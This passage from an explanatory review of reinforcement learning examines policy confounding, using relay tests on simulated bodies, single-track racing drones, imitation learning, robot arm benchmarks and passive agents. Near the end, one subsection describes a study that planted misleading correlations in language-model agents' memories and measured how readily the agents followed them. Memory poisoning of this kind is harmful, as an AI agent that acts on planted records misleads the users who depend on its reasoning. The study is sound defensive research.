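The agent did worst after a change to the filled segments or the starting position. It mostly stood still, and often died before completing a segment. Witty and colleagues checked whether these games were harder by training new agents on them. Those agents earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so difficulty doesn't explain the original agent's poor results. Difficulty may partly explain the results in games with missing enemies, where even an agent trained on them earned only 14%.

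Two further findings fit Suau and colleagues' account. Agents saved earlier in training coped slightly better with changes than the final agent, and agents that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned nearly twice as much reward in the altered games and after taking over from human players. But DQN's replay buffer should offer some protection against policy confounding, so either that protection was incomplete or something else caused the failures.

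Witty and colleagues' analysis of the network suggests a different cause for the failures in unreachable states. They compared the activity of the network's last layer in these states with its activity in the training data, and found that the agent did worst where the two differed most. Under policy confounding, one would expect the reverse, because an agent that has stopped using a variable treats an altered state as a familiar one and acts as usual, as the T-Maze agent did after the ice. The *Amidar* agent instead stood still in states that its network represented as unlike any it had seen. Witty and colleagues made this comparison only for the unreachable states, so the agent's milder failures in off-policy states may or may not have had the same cause.

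## Evidence from simulated bodies and racing drones

Witty and colleagues took their *Amidar* agent off its usual path by having it take over games that people or other agents had started. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh did much the same on a larger scale with simulated robot bodies in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). One trained agent controls the body for a while, then a second agent that has never trained with the first takes over.

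The second agent often falls. Suau and colleagues call this a simple form of policy confounding and suggest that agents overfit to the postures of their own gait. But an agent could also fall in an unfamiliar posture because it never practised there. Lack of practice could also explain why some racing drones can fly only the track they trained on.

### The relay test

Lan and colleagues used four standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, each with a different body: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant and Humanoid, which is the hardest to balance. The agent has to keep its body moving for up to 1,000 steps. Every episode starts from almost the same position, and the simulator ends it early if the body falls.

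They trained agents with four methods: soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which are off-policy; PPO, which is on-policy; and a "robust" variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in the observations. They trained ten agents per method on each task, 160 in all, and every agent served both as the test agent and as the "stranger" that hands over the body.

A fall is informative only if the agent could have avoided it. Lan and colleagues therefore start the test agent only from *controllable* states. A state $s_t$ is controllable if it lies on some trajectory of length $T$ that has a high return and

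$$t \leq T - L,$$

so that at least $L$ steps remain. They set $L$ to 500 and used the strangers to find such states. Each stranger played 200 episodes, from which the researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each. The test agent passed if it kept going for 500 steps without falling.

The table gives failure rates in percent. The first figure in each cell is for agents that continue from their own controllable states, and the second is for agents that take over from others trained with the same method.

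| Task | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

This weakness was hard to see in ordinary episodes. From the usual start, SAC agents fell in 0.6% of Humanoid episodes, 0.2% of Walker2d episodes and 5.8% of Hopper episodes. Taking over from an agent trained with a different method could be even harder. On Humanoid, TD3 agents failed from 96.2% of the states that robust PPO agents had reached. Ant was the exception, probably because its four-legged body is hard to tip over.

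The failure rates vary widely. The 38.0% average for SAC on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points, and it also depends on which agents are used as strangers. When Lan and colleagues trained 40 new SAC agents with random settings and used the best ten as strangers, the original SAC agents failed from only 16.6% of the strangers' states. Lan and colleagues suspect that some of the new agents moved more slowly, which would make it easier to take over from them.

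The agents still failed under a looser criterion than the simulator's definition of falling. In another check, Lan and colleagues let the Humanoid agents continue after the simulator would have stopped them, and counted a failure only if the return over the next 500 steps was below 500, compared with a normal return of about 2,800. SAC agents failed from 31% of other SAC agents' states.

On three of the four tasks, PPO failed more often than SAC and TD3, as expected if on-policy learning encourages policy confounding. This is weak support because the PPO agents trained for one million steps and the others for three million, and SAC is designed to keep its actions varied. PPO also did better than TD3 on the fourth task, Ant.

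### What happens at the handover

Lan and colleagues watched the SAC agents run and saw that each one kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. After a handover, the new agent has to move the body from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Most failures happened during this adjustment. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents on Humanoid, the failure rate was 31% after 100 steps and rose only to 38% by step 500.

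Lan and colleagues also plotted the states that six Humanoid agents passed through. They used t-SNE, which arranges complex data in two dimensions so that similar points lie close together. The six groups of points barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same method.

Suau and colleagues attribute the failures to MuJoCo being deterministic. They argue that an agent with a fixed policy can memorise the best action for each state it visits, and may rely on superfluous features to do so. Only the reliance on superfluous features involves policy confounding. An agent that memorises an action for each full state doesn't treat any two states alike, so it has the same weakness as the Brute. The relay test doesn't identify a superfluous feature that the agents used.

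This kind of narrowness also does not require a large network with room to memorise. Rajeswaran and colleagues, whose work on "trajectory-centric" policies anticipated the relay test, found that linear policies could perform competitively on similar tasks.

### Resetting training to earlier states

Lan and colleagues first tried a compute-intensive remedy. They trained extra SAC agents and started most of a new agent's training episodes from states those agents had reached. With one extra agent, the failure rate on Humanoid against SAC strangers rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that one agent. With eight extra agents the rate fell to 11.4%, and with 16 it was 13.2%.

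Their second remedy, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA), needs no other agents. It resets the simulator to states that the agent itself reached earlier in training:

1. About one episode in ten starts from the usual position and runs for up to 1,000 steps. The others start from a stored state and run for 100.
2. After an episode, the method scores each state by the rewards that followed it, $\mathrm{score}(s_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i$. It stores states that score above a threshold, set so that roughly the top three quarters of recent states qualify.
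3. To choose a starting state, it draws five stored states whose scores are still high enough and picks the one with the lowest Q-value, where the agent expects to do worst.

Full-length ordinary episodes are ten times as long as the others, so the two kinds supply roughly equal numbers of training steps.

When agents took over from SAC strangers, STA reduced the failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% on Humanoid, from 26.9% to 7.3% on Walker2d and from 32.6% to 9.8% on Hopper. The hardest case was taking over from robust PPO agents on Humanoid, where the rate fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. The agents trained for the same three million steps as before, and their ordinary returns did not fall. When the method picked a stored state at random instead of the one with the lowest Q-value, the Humanoid agents failed from 19.7% of SAC strangers' states, compared with 5.8%.

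Each STA agent still ran in a single posture of its own, but it had become much better at returning the body to that posture.

Keeping old data was far less effective. Lan and colleagues enlarged the replay buffer from one million steps to three million, so that it never discarded anything. The failure rate against SAC strangers fell slightly on Humanoid, to 34.1%, but rose on Walker2d, to 41.3%. A larger buffer did protect DQN in the Frozen T-Maze, because old episodes there include the situations that the ice creates. A Humanoid agent's old episodes may contain many falls but few recoveries from another agent's posture.

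### Drones trained on a single track

In drone racing, a quadcopter flies through a series of gates as fast as it can. Wang, Xing and colleagues (*Environment as Policy*, 2024) note that reinforcement learning has produced drones that beat human champions on a known track but fail when the layout changes. Their policy receives the drone's orientation and motion, its previous action, and the relative positions of the corners of the next two gates. It doesn't receive the drone's position on the track, so it has to steer by the gates.

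Drone researchers measured the failure in 2026. They tested policies in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, nine designed by people and 31 generated by a program, with 25 runs on each. A run succeeded if the drone finished at least one lap without crashing. Policies trained on a single track had a success rate of 0.0% on the unseen tracks, compared with 69.8% for a "generalist" policy trained on many tracks. Both kinds received the same inputs, which came from the drone's measured state rather than a camera, so the single-track policies had the information they needed.

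The generalist was about 15% slower than the single-track policies on their own tracks, so specialising does bring some reward. The generalist benefited from the way its tracks were replaced during training, as well as from their variety. Each track was replaced once progress on it had levelled off, and random replacement gave worse results. Variety without such a structure can even prevent learning. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a policy trained without a gradual curriculum completed none of six tracks.

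The 2026 team looked at two cases to find out why single-track policies fail. In the first, they took a policy trained on a figure-of-eight track and added a gate on the path the drone already flew, so it didn't have to change course. The drone cleared the new gate, then became unstable and crashed. In the second, they took a policy trained on a track called Big S and ran it on one called Kidney. The drone turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction Big S had required.

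The researchers conclude that a single-track policy overfits to one high-reward sequence of states and actions. In effect, it follows a memorised trajectory that it found itself.

The policy's memorised behaviour is better described as a chain of reactions than as a fixed series of commands. Each familiar view of the gates leads to the next familiar manoeuvre. The policy can't be open-loop, because a drone replaying fixed commands would have ignored the extra gate and flown on. The drone crashed because its policy responded to the gates, and the extra one changed what it observed.

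The team also mapped the value that each policy's training assigned to different positions. For the single-track policy, high values formed a narrow corridor, while for the generalist they covered a broad region in front of the gate. The team reads the corridor as a sign of memorisation. But if the drone crashes whenever it leaves the corridor, correct estimates would also be low outside it, so the map confirms that the policy is narrow but doesn't explain why.

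### A new start and a new task

The relay test is better for measuring out-of-trajectory generalization. It changes only the agent's starting state and keeps the body, physics and rewards the same as in training. The stranger agents reached those states from the normal starting position, so the test agent could have reached them too. Even the Frozen T-Maze does not meet this standard, because its ice changes the effects of the agent's moves.

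An unseen track changes the task because the gates are in new places and different movements earn the reward. No policy could have led the drone to fly that course during training. Flying it therefore tests out-of-distribution generalization in the broader sense, as does asking the office robot for a glass of water. A complete failure on unseen tracks is consistent with policy confounding, but would be unsurprising even without it.

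The Big S policy also relied on a misleading correlation that came from the task. The first turn on that track goes the same way no matter how the drone flies, just as the coin in the platform game stays at the right-hand end. The extra gate is a mixed case because it changes the track but leaves the old path usable. A relay test for drones would keep the training track and start the policy from positions and speeds that other pilots had reached on it.

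### A misleading proxy or missing data

Policy confounding and missing data both involve states that the agent doesn't visit on its usual path. They differ in what the policy does with such a state. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the information that the policy uses in state $s$, and let

$$Z^{\pi} = \{\Phi(v) : v \in \mathcal{S}^{\pi}\}$$

be all the values that this information takes on the agent's usual path. Suppose that something puts the agent in an unfamiliar state $s$.

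- If $\Phi(s)$ is in $Z^{\pi}$, the policy can't distinguish $s$ from some familiar state, so it does what works there. This is the failure that policy confounding predicts.
- If $\Phi(s)$ is not in $Z^{\pi}$, the policy does receive a sign that something is different, but its training never determined the right response. This is a lack of coverage.

In the second case, the formal definition of policy confounding cannot be applied, because it requires comparing predictions and the policy provides none for a value that never occurs. The boundary between the cases is gradual for continuous measurements such as joint angles, because a new value can be close to a familiar one.

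Suppose a Humanoid agent always runs with its left arm raised, and takes over from a stranger agent that runs with the arm lowered. Because the first agent's arm position never varies, its policy may have learned to ignore the arm, like the row bit in Diversion. The agent then moves its legs as usual and falls because its weight is in the wrong place. Alternatively, the policy may still respond to the arm, but arbitrarily, because it was never trained with the arm lowered. The fall would look the same in both cases, so observing it would not show which explanation is correct.

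Some of Lan and colleagues' measurements support a lack of coverage as the explanation. On Humanoid, SAC's average Q-value was 590 in the agents' own states. In states reached by other SAC agents, it was 305 when the agents went on to succeed and 103 when they failed. If the agents had mistaken these states for their own, their Q-values should have stayed about as high as usual. On Hopper, however, the corresponding figures were 363, 355 and 337, so the agents there seemed to treat the states almost alike. SAC also uses separate networks for the Q-values and the policy, so the policy might ignore a difference that the Q-network detects.

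The success of STA doesn't settle which explanation is right, because resetting both gives the agent practice in more states and breaks up coincidences between posture and everything else. Lan and colleagues found that the stored states left large areas of the strangers' states uncovered. The STA agents had therefore learned something that carried over to states unlike those they had practised in. This rules out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which an agent can cope only with states close to those in its training data.

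The drone's wrong turn suggests that it relied on a proxy. If missing data were the only cause, we would expect a bad manoeuvre, but not specifically the one that training had rewarded. This is only one example, though, and because the correlation came from the track, it would be a misleading cue of the older kind rather than policy confounding.

The 2026 team also showed that a policy can fail in places where it once practised extensively. They trained one policy on four tracks in turn, with 125 million steps on each. Every time the track changed, success on the earlier ones fell to zero and never recovered. This resembles the forgetting that Suau and colleagues suspect, but each new track required new behaviour, whereas an agent that has settled into a routine continues with the same task.

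To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to change the suspected feature while keeping the relevant state fixed, as the signal-swap test does in the T-Maze. This is easy for a clock that has no effect on the body but harder for posture, because a different posture can call for a different action. The researcher could instead keep the posture readings fixed and change what they may be standing in for, such as the body's speed or height. If a broadly trained agent then changes its action and the test agent doesn't, the test agent is probably relying on posture.

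Neither study did this. In the relay test, posture, speed and every other part of the state changed together. The extra gate came closer, because it changed the drone's observations while leaving a usable path in place. But the gate was part of the task, so responding to it was appropriate, and it may also have produced a view unlike any in training. The drone's commands just before the crash could help to distinguish confounding from a lack of training coverage. If they matched a manoeuvre from another part of the lap, the policy probably treated the new view as a familiar one. A lack of coverage would be more likely if the commands matched nothing the drone normally did.

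In the T-Maze, agents used the signal near the goals and later stopped, which is hard to explain by a lack of practice alone. Lan and colleagues ran the relay test only on finished agents, so running it on copies saved earlier in training would provide another check. If the earlier copies could take over from strangers and the finished ones couldn't, the agents must have lost an ability they once had.

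## Evidence from learning on another policy's data

The agents in the mazes and the relay test gathered their own training data. Many systems instead learn from recordings of a person or another agent, so they have no control over the behaviour policy. That policy can create the same kind of correlation as the learner's own. If every recording from the Frozen T-Maze shows the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, location predicts the reward as well as it does for an agent that settled on those routes itself.

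The learner can't break the correlation by acting differently, whereas an agent that gathers its own data sometimes strays and meets a counterexample. These recordings contain no counterexamples, so training on them for longer doesn't reveal any. The learner must eventually act with its own policy, which never matches the recorded one exactly, so it can leave the recorded paths even when no ice or blocked corridor forces it off them.

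Suau distinguishes policy confounding from earlier work on imitation because the learner in that work does not help form the correlations. Depending on the study, the recorded policy, the task or the researchers formed them.

### Causal confusion

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a driving example of how this can fail. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light nearly always accompanies braking, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When this network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake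 while the light is off. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill), the one-legged Hopper, and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. Agents trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. One group of imitators saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. The other group saw random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol. Both groups had the same kind of network and the same demonstrations.

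The imitators that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. Both groups predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings, and in *Pong* the group that played worse predicted them better. Testing on held-out recordings, the usual check for overfitting, therefore doesn't detect this problem, because those recordings come from the same expert and contain the same correlation.

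Only the previous action differed between the groups, which is strong evidence that it caused the failures. But the researchers added this cue themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such cues occur naturally. For a more natural case, they cite driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues' *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, imitators that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than imitators without them, but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The spread was wide in both groups (5.72 and 2.55, respectively), and nobody tested whether the first group was copying its past movements.

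The expert's policy does create the correlation in the braking example. The light comes on under any policy, but it predicts the driver's next action only because drivers keep braking for a while. If a driver pressed the pedals at random, the light would carry no information about the next press. The formal definition of policy confounding doesn't quite cover this case, because it compares predictions of rewards and transitions, whereas an imitator predicts actions. The corresponding inequality for an expert with policy $b$ would be

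$$P^{b}(a \mid z) \neq P^{b}(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z)).$$

If $z$ is the dashboard light, the left side is high for braking but the right side is not, because switching the light on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake.

### What recordings leave out

Standard causal discovery methods can fail to identify which variables in the recordings influence the expert. These methods test whether a variable still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. de Haan and colleagues applied this test to MountainCar, with two variables that influence the expert and a misleading third, the previous action. Without the past taken into account, the two causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the previous action carried 0.654. Given the past, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. The test would therefore indicate that none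 of the three variables influences the expert.

The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action determine the current state, so the current state adds almost no information. The same determinism is why the state can be identified from a clock in Watch the Time.

The researchers trained one network that could work from any subset of the variables. They then let it act in the environment with different subsets and compared the total rewards, which gave them information that the recordings lacked. After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, this method performed nearly as well as imitators without the extra variable, and the researchers confirmed that it had selected the true causes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an established method in which the imitator practises in the environment, learned Hopper about equally well with and without the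 previous action, but it needed about 1,500 episodes.

A smaller intervention, setting the system's initial state without questioning the expert, may be enough. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this intervention to decide which variables to hide from the imitator. Under certain assumptions, the method provably never hides a variable that influences the expert, but the paper demonstrates it only on two simple control tasks.

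### The copycat problem

An imitator can work out what the expert just did even without a dashboard light, because two successive camera frames show how the car moved and so reveal whether the driver was braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting failure the *copycat problem* and describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. If a recording contains 100 actions and the driver switches from brake to throttle once, a policy that repeats the previous action predicts 98 of the last 99 actions correctly, but it never starts moving when it drives the car itself.

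They looked for this behaviour in six simulated MuJoCo bodies, including Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. The imitators observed the positions of the joints but not their velocities, so they needed at least two observations to know how the body was moving. To measure copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. A low error means past actions almost determine the next one.

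The error was lower for the imitators than for the experts on all six tasks. It was 0.0011 compared with 0.0086 on Hopper, and 0.018 compared with 0.693 on Humanoid. Across the tasks, imitators whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's also earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. One Walker2d imitator fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

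Predictable actions can also result from failure, since a body that has fallen or never started moving may keep receiving similar commands. The stronger evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' attempt to remove the shortcut. They trained the imitator against an opposing network that predicted the previous action from the imitator's internal features. The opposing network also received the next action, so the imitator had to discard only the information about the previous action that didn't help predict the next one. They also used an *information bottleneck*, which penalizes the total amount of information passing through the network.

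The table gives average rewards over five training runs. The last column is for the experts, which could also observe velocities.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with both measures | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | -38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | -79 | -64 | -54 | -10 |
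| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

With the opposing network alone, the Hopper imitator's error in predicting the expert's actions rose more than tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, yet its reward rose from 293 to 683. This is what one would expect if much of its earlier accuracy came from copying. The explanation is less clear on HalfCheetah, where the bottleneck alone, which discards information in general, was enough to earn a reward of 1,260.

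The second observation also helped on five of the six tasks because it supplied the missing velocities, but the imitators gained less from it than they could have. As in the driving example, the correlation came from the expert's policy, whose actions change smoothly from one step to the next.

The copycat fails even in the ordinary environment, whereas the agent in the T-Maze does well until something pushes it off its route. The copycat's own behaviour makes its rule fail, because the recorded driver eventually pressed the throttle and the copycat doesn't.

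### Robots that repeat demonstrated movements

Imitation is now a common way to train *vision-language-action models*, large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes to the objects' starting positions, and that success rates above 90% are normal.

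They also made larger changes to the tasks. One instruction asks the robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty spot where it usually stood. A meaningless instruction such as "xxx" produced almost the same movement as the real one. When they moved the target object more than 0.2 units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed. The stronger π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

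Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall action sequences and layouts from training. The movement towards an empty spot supports this well. Grasping the soup is weaker evidence, because the model has to produce some movement and the soup stood where the dressing should have been. The models do not ignore instructions altogether, however. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", π0's average success rate was only 26.25%.

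With the generic command, π0 still succeeded in 43.4% of attempts on the tasks where the objects vary, but in only 2.2% on the group called LIBERO-Goal. As *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) explains, LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and varies only what the robot should do with them. The scene therefore can't identify the task, whereas in the other groups it can at least give a hint. Since LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks, a robot that always carried out the same one would succeed about 10% of the time. The lower rate of 2.2% suggests that the generic command disrupted the robot's behaviour as well as removing information.

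In LIBERO's training data, the instruction, the look of the scene and the position of the target are largely correlated, so a model could learn to rely on any of them. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) argues that the instruction can override what the camera shows, and includes tests with moved target objects. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies the logic of the T-Maze's signal swap to four robot policies. The robot and the scene start in the same state each time, and only the instruction changes, either by replacing a noun or by using a random sentence.

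These correlations mostly come from the tasks. The salad dressing is in the same place whether the demonstrator reaches for it or waves the arm at random, just as the coin stays at the end of its level. Moving the bottle also changes the movement the task requires, so it tests generalization to a new situation rather than to a new path through a familiar one. A successor benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, includes a closer test, in which the robot's starting state changes while the objects and the instruction can stay the same. *PAIR* (2026) lists this as one of the benchmark's seven kinds of change.

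### Passive and tandem agents

An agent can also learn by reinforcement from another agent's experience, using the recorded rewards. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a *tandem* design. An active agent learns in the usual way while a second agent trains on the same data in the same order. The two differ only in their initial network weights, yet the second performs worse.

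Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, extended the design to DreamerV3. This method learns a *world model*, which predicts what follows each action, and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. They compared three agents on 31 tasks:

- The active agent gathered its own data.
- The tandem agent received the active agent's training samples in their original order.
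- The passive agent could draw on the active agent's complete store of experience from the start.

The tandem and passive agents often did worse than the active agent, and tandem agents did worst. In a simple maze where a point must travel from one corner to the opposite one, only the active agent reached the goal. The researchers counted how often the training data contained each cell on an agent's final route. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The passive and tandem agents had entered areas the active agent had seldom visited.

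Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. If the world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy goes there. The active agent then collects data there and corrects the model, while an agent with fixed data can't correct the error. Ostrovski and colleagues had given a similar explanation, based on errors in value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions. Both explanations concern gaps in the data rather than reliance on a misleading variable.

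The tandem result also shows that correlations in the data can't fully explain the passive agent's failure, since the active agent succeeded with the same data. They could still contribute. Suppose a passive learner in the T-Maze trains only on recordings of a settled agent. It has never seen anyone move down after a green signal, and its network happens to overestimate that move, so it takes the lower path. If it has also stopped using the signal there, it continues to the purple goal and receives -1. An active agent would learn from that penalty, but the passive learner repeats the mistake indefinitely. The first error comes from missing data, and the second comes from a correlation that the recorded policy created, which may not have harmed the recorded agent itself.

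Neither study tested this possibility. Chen and colleagues did test whether the world model fully explained the offline agents' poor performance, by giving them a model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training. The agents' performance still suffered, to varying degrees, so the policy also contributed. An offline agent could match the active agent's performance after collecting new interactions amounting to as little as 6% of its dataset. This result fits the self-correction account, but new experience would also break a misleading correlation.

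### Learned models and unfamiliar policies

A learned model may have to evaluate unfamiliar policies even when the agent collects all its own data. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of the rewards and values that follow from its actions and uses it to plan. To find an improvement, it must use the model to evaluate policies other than those that produced the training data. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He et al., 2024) concluded that the model doesn't generalise well to unseen policies, which limits how much planning can improve on the current one. Suau lists the study among the empirical evidence for policy confounding.

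The T-Maze shows how policy confounding could cause such a failure. Suppose a model is trained on the settled agent's data and drops the signal after the first step. Ignoring the small step penalties, it predicts +1 for reaching the green goal by the upper path and +1 for reaching the purple goal by the lower path. After a green signal, a planner using this model expects +1 whether it first moves up or down. The true rewards are +1 for up and -1 for down. The model is perfectly accurate for the policy that produced its data, but it predicts no advantage for that policy's first move over the alternative.

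In this example, the learner's own policy creates the correlation. But a model can also be wrong about another policy because that policy takes actions the data don't contain. Poor evaluation of unseen policies can therefore result from policy confounding but doesn't establish it. Both problems have similar practical consequences, which is why methods such as Deep SPI limit how much each update can change the policy.

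### When the recorded policy saw more than the learner

In all these cases, the learner could in principle have used the right variable. *Hidden confounding* arises when the recorded policy acted on something that the learner can't observe at all. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with a hidden variable $u$ that can influence the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state. The recorded average reward for action $a$ in the visible state $s$ can then differ from the reward for choosing $a$ deliberately:

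$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, a] \neq \mathbb{E}[r \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)].$$

The intervention here sets the action, whereas in the definition of policy confounding it sets the variables in the representation.

One example is a version of *Pong* in which the demonstrator sees the whole screen but the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. Central shots therefore look better in the recordings than they are.

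Suppose the opponent is in a corner 20% of the time. The demonstrator then plays a central shot and always wins the point, for a reward of +1. Otherwise it plays to the side, for an average of +0.5. The records favour central shots, +1 to +0.5. But if a central shot always loses when the opponent is elsewhere, a learner that plays nothing else will average

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6.$$

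More recordings from the same demonstrator wouldn't help, because the missing variable would still be missing. Li and colleagues instead calculate the lowest value that an action could have, given the records:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\left[\tilde{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

$$\qquad + \, \bigl(1 - P(a \mid s)\bigr)\left[r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right].$$

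Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator chose $a$ in $s$, $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{T}$ are the recorded average reward and transition probabilities, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The first part of the bound uses the records from occasions when the demonstrator took the action, and the second assumes the worst possible outcome on all other occasions. Ignoring future rewards, the bound in the example is -0.6 for a central shot and $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.2$ for a side shot, so a cautious learner plays to the side.

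Their neural-network version, Causal DQN, outperformed ordinary DQN in tests on twelve altered Atari games whenever the learner and the demonstrator had different inputs and there was a hidden confounder. But the *Pong* experiment doesn't isolate confounding. Two DQN agents that learned from the recordings failed, but so did one that played the masked game itself, without recordings. Not seeing the opponent may have made the game too hard for all three.

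The demonstrator's policy creates the correlation in *Pong*. If the demonstrator chose its shots without regard to the opponent, central shots would gain no undeserved advantage. Something similar happens in the T-Maze. Once the agent's network drops the signal, the signal acts like a hidden variable that influences both the agent's path and the reward. However, the T-Maze agent could recover the signal by using its memory again, which the *Pong* learner cannot do because it never had the hidden information.

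### Planted correlations in agents' memories

Language-model agents often keep a memory of earlier tasks and retrieve parts of it when they face a new one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests whether misleading correlations in this memory affect the agent's reasoning. The researchers searched recorded trajectories from four sets of tasks for pairs of variables that were correlated although neither influenced the other. They then inserted records of these correlations into the agents' memories and asked questions designed to trigger them.

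One set of tasks, ALFWorld, consists of household chores in a text-based simulation. The table gives results for the model Qwen3.6-27B with no memory and with two of the four memory systems. The last two columns give the percentage of cases in which the agent reasoned from a planted correlation, first when the records include the common cause and then when they don't.

| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Common cause recorded | Common cause not recorded |
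|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 |

Memory helped with ordinary tasks but made the agent much more likely to follow the planted correlations. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because an agent without a memory can't retrieve planted records. Because the researchers planted the misleading records themselves, the experiment measures how readily agents follow them, not how often such records arise in practice.

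Some of the questions also blur the difference between prediction and intervention. In one example, agents that visit the fridge first tend to succeed, because they are mostly doing chores that involve cooling something. The correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.03 after controlling for the type of chore. The agent has to say whether a task will succeed, given that someone visited the fridge first, and the researchers count "yes" as the spurious answer. "Yes" is a reasonable prediction if the type of chore is unknown, although it would be a mistake to visit the fridge first in order to succeed.

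In another example, the correlation comes from the agents' policies rather than the type of chore. Well-tuned agents explore in a spiral and also succeed more often. Because the records don't include how good each agent's policy was, spiralling appears to lead to success. The policy varies between records here, unlike in the T-Maze, so it is a confounder in the strict sense.

The researchers also warn of a feedback loop in which an agent acts on a misleading memory and stores the result as further support for it. This would be closer to policy confounding than anything they tested, because the agent's own behaviour would sustain the correlation. Testing it would require agents that fill their own memories over many tasks, with no planted records.

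## Trials of remedies

Suau and colleagues write that they have no complete solution to policy confounding. They tried existing techniques that widen the range of trajectories in the training data, so that the agent keeps encountering situations where its shortcut fails. Later researchers instead changed how strongly each sample affects the agent, or how far one update can move the policy.

### Larger buffers and added noise

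In the Frozen T-Maze, Suau and colleagues compared DQN agents whose replay buffers could hold 100,000 experiences with agents whose buffers could hold 10,000. The agents with small buffers got worse on the ice after the early exploration phase. Buffer size also mattered in Key2Door and Diversion.

The agents took no random actions after step 20,000, so by step 30,000 a small buffer held none, while the large one still held all of them. The large buffer would lose them too by step 120,000, so if training continues for long enough, a larger buffer only postpones the problem.

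An agent can also keep producing counterexamples by sometimes acting at random. When DQN kept choosing a random action 10% of the time, it handled the ice even with the small buffer. A direct route through the maze takes about eight moves, so the chance that an episode contains at least one random choice is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%.

PPO has no fixed exploration rate and relies instead on an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Suau and colleagues therefore added the noise to the environment, which replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. PPO's return on the ice then no longer fell after the agent had settled on a policy. With this much noise, the agent sometimes lands on the wrong path during training, so ignoring the signal lowers its reward in training as well.

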